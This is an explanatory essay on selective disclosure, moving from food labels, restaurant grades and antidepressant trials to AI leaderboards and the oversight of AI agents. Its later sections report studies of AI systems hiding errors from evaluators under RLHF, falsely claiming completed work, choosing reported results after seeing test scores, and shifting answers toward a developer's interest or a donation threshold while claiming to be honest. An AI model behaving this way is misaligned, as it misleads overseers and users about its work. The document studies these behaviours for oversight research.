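A disclosure law lets researchers observe the same sellers before and after buyers learn the facts. Only a drop in sales of the previously unlabeled salad dressings as a group would show that buyers had been too trusting. The fall in sales of the fattest dressings is not enough, because in the example of the three dressings, even a buyer who had correctly expected 14 grams would buy less of the one that turned out to contain 18.

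Golan, Kuchler and Krissoff write in *Do Food Labels Make a Difference?* that mandatory labels may at first affect what manufacturers produce more than what shoppers choose. A company may change its recipe to avoid printing an embarrassing number. A comparison of sales before and after a labeling law would then mix the effects of new information and new products.

The best-known study of a disclosure law concerns restaurants in Los Angeles County. In November 1997, a local television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty kitchens, and within two months the county began issuing a grade card after every inspection. Jin and Leslie, in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, followed 13,544 restaurants from 1996 to 1998. Before the cards, a restaurant's revenue did not vary with its hygiene score, but once the cards were in use, A restaurants earned about 5% more than B restaurants.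 According to the Transparency Policy Project's report of their results, revenue rose 5.7% for A restaurants and 0.7% for B restaurants, and fell 1% for C restaurants.

So diners care about hygiene, but before the cards they either did not know how clean a given restaurant was or did not act on what they knew. They probably had some information. In the magazine Choices, Jin and Leslie note that customers can see whether a bathroom is clean and can learn from experience. They also note that chain restaurants had better hygiene than others even before the cards, apparently because they had a reputation to protect.

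A later study in San Francisco also found that diners respond to poor grades. When hygiene scores appeared on Yelp, purchase intentions for restaurants with low scores fell by 12% relative to those with higher scores (Dai and Luca, 2018, *Digitizing Disclosure*). Indifference to grades therefore cannot be a general explanation for why diners would fail to react to a missing one, but the study does not show what they think when no score appears.

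Jin and Leslie also reported that the cards reduced hospital admissions for foodborne illness by 20%. Inspection scores had risen too, but inspectors might have become more generous once grades affected a restaurant's business. The drop in admissions suggested that kitchens really were cleaner.

A later study did not support the hospital result. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, extended the hospital data from five years to 26 and found that a large salmonella outbreak had struck Southern California before the cards were introduced. Jin and Leslie had compared Los Angeles with the rest of the state, which the outbreak had affected less, so the return to normal looked like an effect of the cards. The same method produced nearly identical apparent effects in other Southern California counties that had not changed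 their grading. When Ho and colleagues corrected the comparison, the effect in Los Angeles disappeared.

Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on revenue and inspection scores, and they offer no evidence against them. But without the hospital result, it is less clear how much of the rise in scores came from cleaner kitchens and how much from lenient inspectors. This matters outside Los Angeles too, because nearly 30 jurisdictions have adopted restaurant grading since the original study. Officials or commentators cited the hospital finding in 61% of the adoption debates Ho and colleagues identified.

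Los Angeles also allowed a comparison of voluntary and compulsory disclosure. Every restaurant received a card after its next inspection, but each city decided whether restaurants had to display it. At the end of 1998, about a third of restaurants had a card that they were free to hide. If diners took a hidden card as bad news, these restaurants would have had nearly as much reason to clean up as those that had to display theirs. Consistent with this, Jin and Leslie found only a small difference in hygiene scores between the two groups. They caution, however, that the restaurants with a choice may have expected to lose it soon, and most of the cities that initially had no display requirement adopted one within a year.

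## Records of tests that went unreported

When someone has kept a record of every test, researchers can compare what a reader would conclude by taking the published results at face value with what the full record supports. This comparison shows how selected the published evidence was. To find out how far it misled anyone, researchers would also have to measure what readers believed.

### Antidepressant trials

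A company that wants to sell a drug in the United States must register its trials with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and name their main outcome in advance. It must then report that outcome to the FDA, whether or not the drug did well. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) compared the FDA's files on 12 antidepressants with the journal articles available to doctors. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) did the same for four newer drugs, which the FDA approved from 2008 to 2013.

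| | 12 older drugs | 4 newer drugs |
|---|---|---|
| Trials in the FDA's files | 74 | 30 |
| Positive trials | 38 | 15 |
| Positive trials published as positive | 37 | 15 |
| Trials that were not positive | 36 | 15 |
| Of these, published as not positive | 3 | 7 |
| Of these, published in a way that looked positive | 11 | 2 |
| Of these, unpublished | 22 | 6 |
| Effect size in the FDA's files | 0.31 | 0.24 |
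| Effect size in journals | 0.41 | 0.29 |

The effect size is the difference between the drug and placebo groups, measured in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one. For the older drugs, 94% of the published trials looked positive, but only 51% of all trials were positive. The average effect size looked 32% larger in the journals than it was.

In the 11 older trials that looked positive only in their published articles, the drug had failed on the main outcome. Nine of the articles omitted that outcome, and the other two gave it less prominence than a better result. Few journal articles on these drugs said which outcome was the main one, so a reader would naturally assume it was the first one reported.

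Missing trials account for slightly more of the inflation than favorable reporting does. By the FDA's figures, leaving out the unpublished trials raised the apparent average effect from 0.31 to 0.37. The way articles reported the published trials then raised it to 0.41. Favorable reporting can also inflate results by itself. Companies published every trial of fluoxetine (Prozac), but *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials* reports that its effect was still 10% smaller in the FDA's data than in the journals.

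A doctor who trusted the published results would have overestimated the effect of the older drugs by about a third. One who suspected missing trials and cut the published figure by a quarter would have been about right on average. But the overestimate ranged from 11% to 69% depending on the drug, and the doctor could not have known which drugs needed a larger cut. Turner and colleagues warn that selective publication can lead to inappropriate prescribing, but they did not measure what doctors believed or prescribed.

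They also could not tell whether companies had failed to submit the missing trials or journals had rejected them. Their count of unpublished trials is probably somewhat too high, because they ignored articles that covered several trials at once. In the FDA's data, each of the 12 drugs did better than a placebo when all its trials were combined, so the results do not mean that the drugs don't work.

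Trial reporting was less selective for the newer drugs, but some of the selection was severe. Of seven vilazodone trials, only the two positive ones appeared in journals, so a reader would have seen two successes in two attempts. Two failed trials of desvenlafaxine appeared only in a joint article, which used a different method for handling dropouts and led with a positive combined result.

By contrast, the two newest drugs, levomilnacipran and vortioxetine, showed no reporting bias, so a doctor who applied the old discount to them would have underrated them. Turner and colleagues think that new rules on registering trials probably contributed to the improvement, though they could not test whether the fall in inflation was statistically significant. When they counted only doses that the FDA had clearly approved, the inflation for the newer drugs disappeared. But that restriction excludes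 many of the failures that companies had reason to hide, because the FDA approves doses that did well in trials.

### Private tests on an AI leaderboard

Chatbot Arena is a website where people enter a question, see answers from two unnamed AI models and vote for the better one. The site uses the votes to score and rank the models, and AI companies and journalists follow the ranking closely. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that some companies had privately tested many variants of a model there and published the score of only one. In a sample of votes from January to March 2025, they identified 27 private variants from Meta, which was about to release its Llama 4 models, and 10 from Google. They found none from academic laboratories. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard.

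A company that publishes only its best score can benefit in two ways. It may find a variant that voters really prefer, or one that was merely lucky in its votes. If all the variants are equally good, the winner's score is too high by an amount that grows roughly with

√(log N / v),

where N is the number of variants and v is the number of votes each receives. Four times as many votes cut the inflation in half, while going from 10 variants to 50 raises it by less than half.

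Singh and colleagues tested the effect of luck by entering the same model twice without telling the site's operator, LMArena. The two entries scored 1069 and 1052, and four other models ranked between them. LMArena points out in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the margins of error overlap, so the difference may be noise. It probably was, but a company that can publish the higher score and drop the lower one benefits from noise. If the margins, about 20 points in each direction, are the usual 95% margins, the best of 27 identical entries would score about 20 points too high on average.

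LMArena itself estimates that a model's score is inflated by about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. On the leaderboard's scale, a model with an 11-point lead should win about 52% of votes against its rival, and one with a 100-point lead about 64%.

Singh and colleagues also ran a simulation that produced much larger gains, but they report these inconsistently. In one place they say that 10 variants add about 100 points, and in another that 20 variants add about 50. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a critique, objects that the simulation combines luck with real differences between variants, and that helping developers find their best model is part of a benchmark's job. Real differences may well account for most of the gain. When Singh and colleagues entered two different versions of another Cohere model, they scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models in between. If gaps of that size are typical,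 they would be enough to produce the 50-point gain, although one pair of models is weak evidence.

If the differences are real, the published score can be accurate for the published variant and still mislead readers. Some will take a high rank to mean that the model is good in general, when the company may have picked the variant this site's voters liked most. They may also assume that the company's other models are better than a rival's, though the rival may have entered only one.

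Readers may also assume that the model with the high score is the one they can use. In a statement quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2025), the leaderboard's operator said Meta should have made it clearer that its Llama 4 entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". The operator said it would also add the publicly available version.

Nobody has published the scores of Meta's other private variants, and Singh and colleagues did not have access to them. They know roughly how many variants Meta tested, but not how many points it gained by choosing among them.

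In its reply, LMArena promised to mark a model's score as provisional until the model had received 2,000 votes after release, if the developer had tested more than 10 variants at once. These votes help because the developer did not use them to choose which variant to release. But if the score weights all votes equally, adding 2,000 new votes to 3,000 old ones still leaves 60% of the inflation from luck.

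LMArena's September 2025 rules apply a similar label to any model that collected votes before its release, until the model has "enough" new votes. The operator now calls itself Arena, and its rules, as updated in April 2026, require developers to confirm in writing that the model they tested is the one they will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model from the leaderboard until it can test the released version.

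These changes reduce the effect of luck and make it harder to substitute a different model. However, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* still allows developers to test several variants privately, and Arena shares those results only with the developer. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to limit the number of private variants and publish every score permanently. Without either measure, a reader who wants to correct for selection still has to guess how many variants a developer tested.

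### Two published scores for GPT-6 Astra

A sender can also mislead by emphasizing one published result over another. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of games in which an AI model must work out the rules and the goal for itself. In September 2026, ARC Prize, the organization behind the test, published two scores for OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra, as its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains. Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. A harness is the software that connects the model to the game and determines, among other things, what the model can remember between moves.

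With the Standard harness, every model has to rely on the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations, using features that OpenAI designed. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies, and the Provider Adapter to see how well a model does with its maker's own tools.

OpenAI's launch announcement opens by giving Astra's score as 99.9%, in a sentence that does not mention the harness. Both scores were public, so a reader could easily have found the lower one. OpenAI had argued for this kind of setup before Astra's launch, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), so it did not invent the argument to justify the 99.9% score.

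The figure became misleading when people compared it with the 7.8% that an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored on the Standard harness. That comparison suggests an improvement of 92 percentage points, but on the same harness the improvement was 55 points. The technology news site TNW admits in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its launch coverage made this comparison without mentioning the different harnesses. Willison, by contrast, reported both of Astra's scores and explained the difference. Nobody measured how many readers believed the misleading comparison.

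ARC Prize tested six levels of reasoning effort on the Provider Adapter. The best score was 99.9% and the average was 98.3%, so choosing the best made little difference. Almost all of the gap between the two headline scores came from the choice of harness.

### AI systems that choose which results to report

Some AI systems now run experiments and write papers about them with little human help. They can produce many results quickly and then choose among them. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) examines how two such systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, make that choice.

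In machine learning, researchers normally develop a method on one set of data and save another, the test set, for a single check at the end. Reporting the best of several test-set scores defeats the purpose of that check. To find out whether the two systems do this, Luo and colleagues took five candidate experiments from each of 20 projects. The candidates ranked in the same order during development and on the test set. The researchers then reversed the test scores, so that the best candidate in development appeared to do worst on the test. A system that ignored test scores would have made the same choices as before.

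| | AI Scientist v2, original scores | AI Scientist v2, reversed test scores | Agent Laboratory, original scores | Agent Laboratory, reversed test scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the best candidate in development | 82% | 31.5% | 78.5% | 43.5% |
| Chose the worst candidate in development | 0% | 49% | 1% | 10% |

Both systems therefore let test scores influence what they report, though the influence is much stronger in The AI Scientist v2. The experiment does not show how much this inflates the results in their ordinary papers, where the same candidate may do best on both sets of data. Both systems used models from 2025 or earlier, so current models may behave differently.

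Luo and colleagues found no sign that the systems deliberately picked flattering measures of success. When the instructions listed one measure first, Agent Laboratory reported only that measure in all 20 runs, even when another would have made its results look better. But The AI Scientist v2 chose easy tests more often when the instructions included the best previous scores, with the share from the easiest group rising from 18% to 47%. Both systems also sometimes used only part of the data, or made up their own, without reporting this in their papers.

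Luo and colleagues then tested whether a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, could detect the selection when told what to look for. It judged 200 projects, half of them with results selected after the test scores were known. With only the finished paper, it was right 53.5% of the time, barely better than chance, and it missed about two thirds of the projects with selected results. When it also had the system's logs and code, it was right 70% of the time. This shows that the selection is hard to detect from the paper alone, but the test did not measure how much a reader who missed it would overrate the findings.

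Logs can help only if they include the rejected results. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of such systems, warns that an agent that runs many tests and reports the one that passes is p-hacking (trying analyses until one looks significant), whether or not it recognizes this. The survey adds that a typical system does not record the comparisons the agent discarded.

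## People who oversee AI systems from a partial record

An AI agent may open hundreds of files, run commands for an hour and then give its user a half-page summary. The user has to judge the work from that summary, perhaps with a few outputs or part of the log. A doctor who reads only the published trials is in a similar position, but the judgments of people who oversee an AI can also change how it behaves. Developers train many language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare outputs and the model learns to produce what they prefer. If people can't see a failure, this training may reward the model for hiding it, even though nobody intends that.

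### Training on what evaluators can see

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, model an evaluator who sees a record o of an AI system's work but not the full history s. The evaluator gives each possible history a probability B(s | o) and values the record at the average

score(o) = Σ B(s | o) × G(s),

where G(s) is what history s is really worth to the evaluator. When comparing two records, the evaluator usually prefers the one with the higher score. With enough comparisons, standard RLHF recovers these scores and trains the system to maximize them as if they were the true values.

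In one of the paper's examples, an assistant installs a graphics driver and can then try to install CUDA, which needs the driver. The log normally shows both successes and errors, but the assistant can suppress error messages, so that a failed attempt leaves the same log as no attempt. This conceals the failure even though everything in the log is true.

Suppose the evaluator values a full installation at 11 points, the driver alone at 1, a failed attempt with a visible error at −4 and a failed attempt with a hidden error at −5. Half of all attempts succeed. When CUDA does not appear in the log, the evaluator thinks there is a 50% chance that the assistant hid a failure, so it values the log at (1 − 5)/2 = −2. Since a visible error scores −4, the assistant gains 2 points by hiding it.

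| After installing the driver, the assistant | True average value | Average score at 50% suspicion | Average score at 90% suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1 | −2 | −4.4 |
| Tries CUDA and shows errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Tries CUDA and hides errors | 3 | 4.5 | 3.3 |

At 50% suspicion, training favors hiding errors, although the evaluator would be half a point better off seeing them. The trained assistant always attempts the installation, so a log with no mention of CUDA always results from a hidden failure, and the evaluator overrates such a log by 3 points. Training stops favoring hiding errors only when suspicion exceeds 5/6, or 83%.

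Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. The system earns a higher score than the truly best behavior would, and the evaluator overestimates it by more. The opposite problem is overjustification, in which the system does less valuable work to avoid being underestimated. For example, if only a tenth of CUDA attempts succeed, the assistant should stop after the driver. But when the evaluator's suspicion is 90%, stopping scores −4.4 because it looks like a hidden failure, while an open attempt scores −2.5. Training therefore favors an attempt that will probably fail, even though this loses 3.5 points of true value. In another example, the assistant produces a long log that the evaluator would rather not read, to prove that it did the work.

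The paper proves that at least one of these two problems must occur if the record depends only on what happened and the behavior that training favors differs from the best behavior. Making evaluators more suspicious can therefore replace one problem with the other.

### Correcting for the hidden part

An evaluator who knew that the assistant always hides failures would value a log without CUDA at −5. A visible error would then score better, so the assistant would no longer benefit from hiding it, much as in the unraveling argument. More generally, if evaluators knew exactly how the system behaves and reasoned perfectly, the system's average score would equal its true average value. Lang and colleagues consider this case unrealistic.

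Another option is to make the training method account for the evaluator's beliefs instead of changing them. In simulations of four such situations, standard RLHF chose the wrong behavior every time, while a version given the evaluator's beliefs chose the right one in three. In the fourth, the case shown in the table at 50% suspicion, it still hid errors. A successful installation looks the same whether or not the assistant would have hidden an error, so even unlimited feedback would reveal only the average value of the two kinds of success. One of the three correct results involved the same kind of ambiguity, and the paper attributes that result to luck.

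A developer would also have to know what evaluators believe. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, argue that people think in terms of features, such as whether a robot hand has grasped a ball, rather than forming probabilities over complete histories. In a 2017 experiment, evaluators watching a video sometimes approved of a hand that was only in front of the ball. A developer who knew the evaluators believed the hand had grasped the ball could attribute their approval to grasping.

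This approach works only if evaluators' beliefs vary enough. Suppose an evaluator cares whether code is correct and whether it is readable, but believes every program is either both or neither. We can then infer from the ratings how much the evaluator values the two together, but not how much they value each one. Lang and Forré suggest using large AI models to represent evaluators' beliefs, but their paper is theoretical and they do not test the idea.

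### Evaluators before and after training

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether such training makes real people worse at judging a model's work. They used two small models that are now well out of date. One answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers. Thirty-five evaluators, who could see the passage, had three minutes to judge each answer. The other model wrote programs, and 10 students had ten minutes to test each one.

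Training raised evaluators' approval by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely improved the models' accuracy. The table shows how often evaluators were wrong and how often they accepted a wrong answer.

| Task and source of the training reward | Errors before | Errors after | Wrong answers accepted before | Wrong answers accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of similar arguments | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
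| Reading, general preferences between chatbots | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The evaluators spent at least as much time on the trained models' work, so they had not become lazier. In another test, models trained on true correctness misled people far less often, which suggests the flawed reward was the cause.

The reading results mix truthful selection with falsehood. The models sometimes quoted real fragments of the passage out of context and sometimes invented statistics, and Wen and colleagues did not measure the two separately. The programming task is closer to pure selection. Evaluators typically wrote a few simple tests, and training had rewarded programs for passing them. Some wrong programs passed every test an evaluator wrote. The test results were genuine, but they were no longer a fair sample of how the program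 would behave. But the trained model's programs were also harder to read, so selection may not explain the whole increase in errors.

### Overseeing coding agents

A newer experiment used evidence that was true but incomplete. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the supplied checks missed. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions, and they could read the code, run their own examples and question the agent.

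Participants fixed the defect in only 28 of 71 cases (39%). They gave a confidence rating of 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of the missed cases they rated. They did more than the required check in 65 of the 71 cases, but they examined a risk specific to the task in only 40. In 35 cases they produced evidence that could have exposed the defect, and in five of those they saw the evidence but did not recognize what it meant.

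In one task, the code ignored refunds when it calculated a customer's balance. Rerunning the supplied example would not reveal this, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the balance should return to zero. Participants knew that something might be untested but had to work out what. The urn experiment of López-Pérez and colleagues posed a similar difficulty. People who knew only that some balls were missing did little better than those who knew nothing.

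The experiment only partly resembles selective disclosure, because the researchers planted the defects and the agent did not choose which checks to show. It also had no group that saw a random sample of test results. Some participants may have missed the defect because they found the code difficult, whichever checks they saw. Success ranged from 8% to 75% depending on the task, so the overall rate is weak evidence about other kinds of work.

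### What agents leave out of their reports

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) compared agents' reports with logs of their actions. Agents based on 12 recent models were asked to review collections of files and describe the scope of their review. A file counted as opened if the agent had seen even one line unique to it. In 774 of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unopened.

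Reports disclosed the gap in 19.6% of these incomplete reviews, did not mention it in 27.5%, and falsely stated that the review was complete in the other 52.8%. Only the reports that did not mention the gap might count as truthful omission. A language model assigned these labels and no human readers took part, so the figures measure how often reports could mislead, not how often they did.

Among incomplete reviews, the mix of false claims and unmentioned gaps differed greatly between models. Claude Opus 5 never left a gap unmentioned but made a false claim 59% of the time. Grok-4.6 made a false claim 10% of the time but left the gap unmentioned 66% of the time. Grok therefore looks best on false claims alone, but worse than Opus when omissions are counted too.

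Developers publish system cards to document a model's safety. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic's cards for its Claude 5 models score "false completion claims", and OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" as a misaligned behavior. Both concern false claims, so an agent that didn't mention the files it hadn't opened might do well on such measures.

The results also show that a reader's starting assumption can matter more than how the reader interprets silence. If no complete review mentioned a gap, then 988 reports mentioned none, and 37% of those came from complete reviews, compared with 32% of all runs. A reader who knew the overall rate and ignored the silence would be only five percentage points too low, while one who assumed that an agent finishes its work unless it says otherwise would be wrong about 63% of these reports.

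False content is a different problem from omission, because a reader who looks for gaps may see none. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) reports that when a tool fails, agents state a value it never returned, or invent a reason for not giving one, in 10% to 25% of cases, depending on the prompt. In *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a user describes an agent that reported updating 15 files when it had not properly updated one of them. A user who believes such a report has trusted a false statement, so the mistake is not evidence of how well that user would interpret a true but selective one.

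### Influences left unmentioned

A report can also omit what influenced its conclusions. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) tested whether changing an irrelevant detail of a request changed a model's answer. When a user considering an investment asked how likely the AI bubble was to burst, Claude models gave a lower probability if the investment was in Anthropic, their developer, than if it was in OpenAI. Their answers often mentioned a conflict of interest but rarely disclosed that it had changed the estimate. GPT models showed no such bias in this task.

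In another task, models estimated the number of spots on all living giraffes after the user promised to donate to a good cause if the answer fell on one side of a threshold. In one case, the donation depended on an estimate below 40 million. Claude Opus 4.6 first estimated 54 million, then 48 million, then 41 million, and finally answered 36 million. Someone who saw only the answer would not know about the earlier estimates, much as a reader of a published trial may not know about earlier tests. But the model also repeatedly claimed in its summarized reasoning that it was being honest and was unaffected by the threshold, which goes beyond omission.

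In the task closest to selective disclosure, a user considering a less interesting job at another company asked for research papers on how much it matters whether a job is interesting. Some models endorsed the importance of interesting work more or less strongly depending on which companies the user had named, and most models never mentioned this influence. A model could produce this bias while citing only genuine papers, but the bias was measured by how strongly the whole answer endorsed interesting work, so the result does not show whether the choice of papers caused it.

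Betley and colleagues find such biases in models whose developer's documents report high honesty overall. Many of the biases were small, and the researchers used a language model to judge whether the answers disclosed them. They also developed most tasks by testing Claude models first, so the results are not a fair ranking of developers.

### How far the findings about buyers and students carry over

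None of these studies isolates the effect on human overseers of an AI system selecting which true information to show them. An experiment could do so by showing one group a random sample of an agent's genuine test results and another group the same number of its best results. Both groups would know how many tests the agent had run and would estimate how likely its work is to be correct. The laboratory games make it plausible that overseers adjust too little for selection, but they do not establish by how much.

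Studies of persuasion do not fill this gap. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that AI systems were more persuasive than expert humans, apparently because they supplied more information faster. When the researchers limited an AI to human speed and message length, coached experts could match it. This suggests that the amount of information matters, but more facts may also persuade a rational listener. The result does not show whether the facts were true, how selective they were, or whether listeners allowed for what was left out.

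Overseers have some advantages over the students in the games, including expertise. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden defects and beginners 17%, though these groups had only seven and six members. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

Access to an agent's log helps people only if they can find the relevant part. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), participants missed small but important errors when they read a detailed log of an agent's steps. A new interface that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

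Careful checking also takes time. Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not. In interviews, regular AI users said they checked less when they were in a hurry, when little was at stake or when the system had done well before. That can be a sensible use of time. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most oversight experiments use artificial tasks, which may not reflect how people decide what to check.

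Repeated contact helps when people learn how earlier work turned out. After participants in the Python study saw how their first three solutions had done, the share of hidden defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%, although practice may explain some of the increase. A visible failure seemed to make people more careful only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects in the task right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between, and the second figure comes from just six people.

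In the five-number game, receivers who learned the true number after every round nearly stopped guessing too high. Overseers seldom get such feedback. They find out about some failures, but a defect that nobody notices looks like a success. An overseer who learns from this record will overestimate how reliable the agent is and may check its next report even less.

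## Language models as judges of selected evidence

Companies comparing two versions of a chatbot often use another language model to judge the answers, because there may be thousands to score. Language models also review scientific papers, summarize medical evidence and check the work of AI agents. The judge usually gets a fixed input, such as one paper or one report. Unless it has tools to look further, it cannot open another file or check how many failed attempts came before the one it sees. If the prompt does not mention the missing material, the judge has to take it into account unaided, which many of Enke's human participants failed to do.

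### Games with a model as the receiver

The most direct test would have a model play the receiver in the five-number game or the letter game and compare its guesses with the correct ones. It is unclear whether anyone has published such a test. Researchers have had models play related games, but each differs from these two in a way that matters here.

*Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (Cheng, Shen and colleagues, June 2026) turned records from the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, into a game. A model played the court and saw the evidence from a trial in three equal parts, either with the evidence for conviction first or in the reverse order. The first part was therefore a one-sided third of the case. The table shows how often the model would have convicted after seeing only that part, when the prompt told it to update its beliefs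 by Bayes' rule.

| Model | Convicted, defense evidence first | Convicted, prosecution evidence first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 21.9% | 87.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44.7% | 87.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 11.6% | 55.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 56.1% | 93.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 24.2% | 84.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.2% | 46.9% |

These differences are large, but they do not prove selection neglect. A court that thought the order was arbitrary would be right to follow the evidence so far. If it knew one side had chosen the order, it should have been more cautious, but the experiment has no benchmark for how much more. The court also eventually saw all the evidence, so its final verdicts do not show how it would interpret missing evidence. The prompt also mattered a great deal. When Cheng and colleagues told GPT-5 to mix its conclusion with a fixed reference belief, its conviction rates after the first part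 fell to 2.5% and 26.1%.

In *Used Car Salesbots?* (May 2026), Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen had pairs of models bargain over groceries. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and Qwen3.5-9B, each against a copy of itself. In 160 of each model's 320 trials, one side knew both sides' price limits, while the other knew only its own limit and the range its partner's limit fell in. GPT-5.2 rated how credulous the uninformed side was, on a scale where 2 meant evaluating claims critically and 3 meant tending to trust them. The averages ranged from 2.25 to 2.69. The informed side usually withheld information or said misleading things that were technically true, though it was free to lie and sometimes did.

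The uninformed side still got the better deal, averaging 58% to 70% of the available gain. Miceli-Barone and colleagues explain that informed models conceded too much to their partners' opening offers. The credulity ratings therefore measure how trusting a model sounded and are a poor guide to how far its beliefs were from the truth.

A receiver may also learn little from silence when the sender is a model. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), buyers with two kinds of private information avoided revealing it at similar rates, 47.8% and 46.5%. A seller who assumed the worst about a silent buyer would have been wrong nearly as often as one who ignored the silence.

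Language models can draw some inferences from what others choose to say. Karabag, Sobotka and Topcu (2025), in *Do LLMs Strategically Reveal, Conceal, and Infer Information?*, used a party game where all but one player know a secret word. Each player says one related word, and the others try to spot the player who does not know the secret. In games with four GPT-5 players and 16 possible secrets, the informed players caught the uninformed one 64% of the time. But a player who is caught can still win by guessing the secret, and GPT-5 did so every time. Guessing was fairly easy because the informed players gave away too much. No player could stay silent, so the game did not test what models infer from silence.

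### Recommendations and advertisements

A judge can be wary of an interested source without knowing what it left out. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, first tested whether models treat advice differently from information that nobody meant them to see. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet estimated the difference between the numbers of blue and yellow circles in an image, then saw another player's answer. Both models revised their estimates less when the other player had offered the answer as advice than when the models had "spied" on it. Like people, they gave the answer less weight when the two players were competing.

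In a second experiment, language models judged financial, medical and property recommendations from people who ranged from strangers to romantic partners and who stood to gain different amounts. Wu and colleagues asked each language model how trustworthy the person was and how strong the incentive was. They put these ratings into a rational model of advice and calculated the correlation between its predictions and how much the recommendation had influenced the language model, with 1 being a perfect match.

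| Model and task | Correlation with the rational model |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, short scenarios | 0.79 to 0.91 |
| o1 and o3-mini, short scenarios | 0.71 and 0.72 |
| DeepSeek-R1, short scenarios | 0.33 |
| GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B, real advertisements | −0.01 to 0.19 |
| The same three models, told to consider the speaker's motives | 0.03 to 0.31 |

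The advertisements were 300 sponsored segments from YouTube videos, with the brand names removed. The models' ratings of the products were almost unrelated to their estimates of how trustworthy the channel was and how much it gained from the deal. The relationship was generally stronger for short segments than for long ones, so irrelevant detail may have weakened it.

Part of the drop may also have occurred because a model rated each advertisement in a separate conversation. In the short scenarios, it rated all 16 combinations of person and incentive in one conversation, which made the differences between them hard to miss.

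The correlations also cannot show whether a model discounts enough. If a model's ratings were always 20 points too favorable, its correlation with the rational model would still be perfect. The high correlations in the short scenarios therefore show that these models responded to motives in the right direction, but the models could still have been far too trusting.

### Spin in medical abstracts

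Medical journals provide a test closer to selective disclosure. Researchers often "spin" the abstract of a disappointing trial, for example by emphasizing a minor outcome on which the drug did well. In *Caught in the Web of Words*, Yun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave 22 models 30 such abstracts about cancer trials, along with neutral versions that other researchers had written in 2014. The two versions differed in length by at most 25 words, so a preference for longer texts is unlikely to explain the results.

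The models rated the treatment's benefit an average of 3.38 points higher on a scale from 0 to 10 when they read the version with spin. Doctors and researchers who had read the same abstracts in the earlier study rated it 0.71 points higher. All 22 models were more susceptible to spin than these experts. The newest models tested, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, date from 2024, so the comparison may not hold for current models.

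Spin combines omission with slanted wording. The published abstract of one breast cancer trial called the treatment "at least as effective" as its rival, while the neutral version said it was "not more effective". The published abstract also left out the death rates given in the neutral version, which were 35.4% with the treatment and 33.5% with the rival. If a model preferred the published version, the experiment does not show whether the wording, the missing results or both were responsible.

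People who never see the abstract can pick up the same error from a model's summary. When the 22 models rewrote the abstracts in plain language, other models again gave higher ratings to treatments whose abstracts had contained spin. The average difference ranged from 2.47 points with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the rater to 4.32 with OpenBioLLM 70B. No human readers rated these summaries.

Yun and colleagues repeated the main test with 150 abstracts from orthopedics, emergency medicine and obesity research, using neutral versions written by GPT-4o. The difference was smaller, at 1.99 points, perhaps because GPT-4o removed less of the spin than the human editors had.

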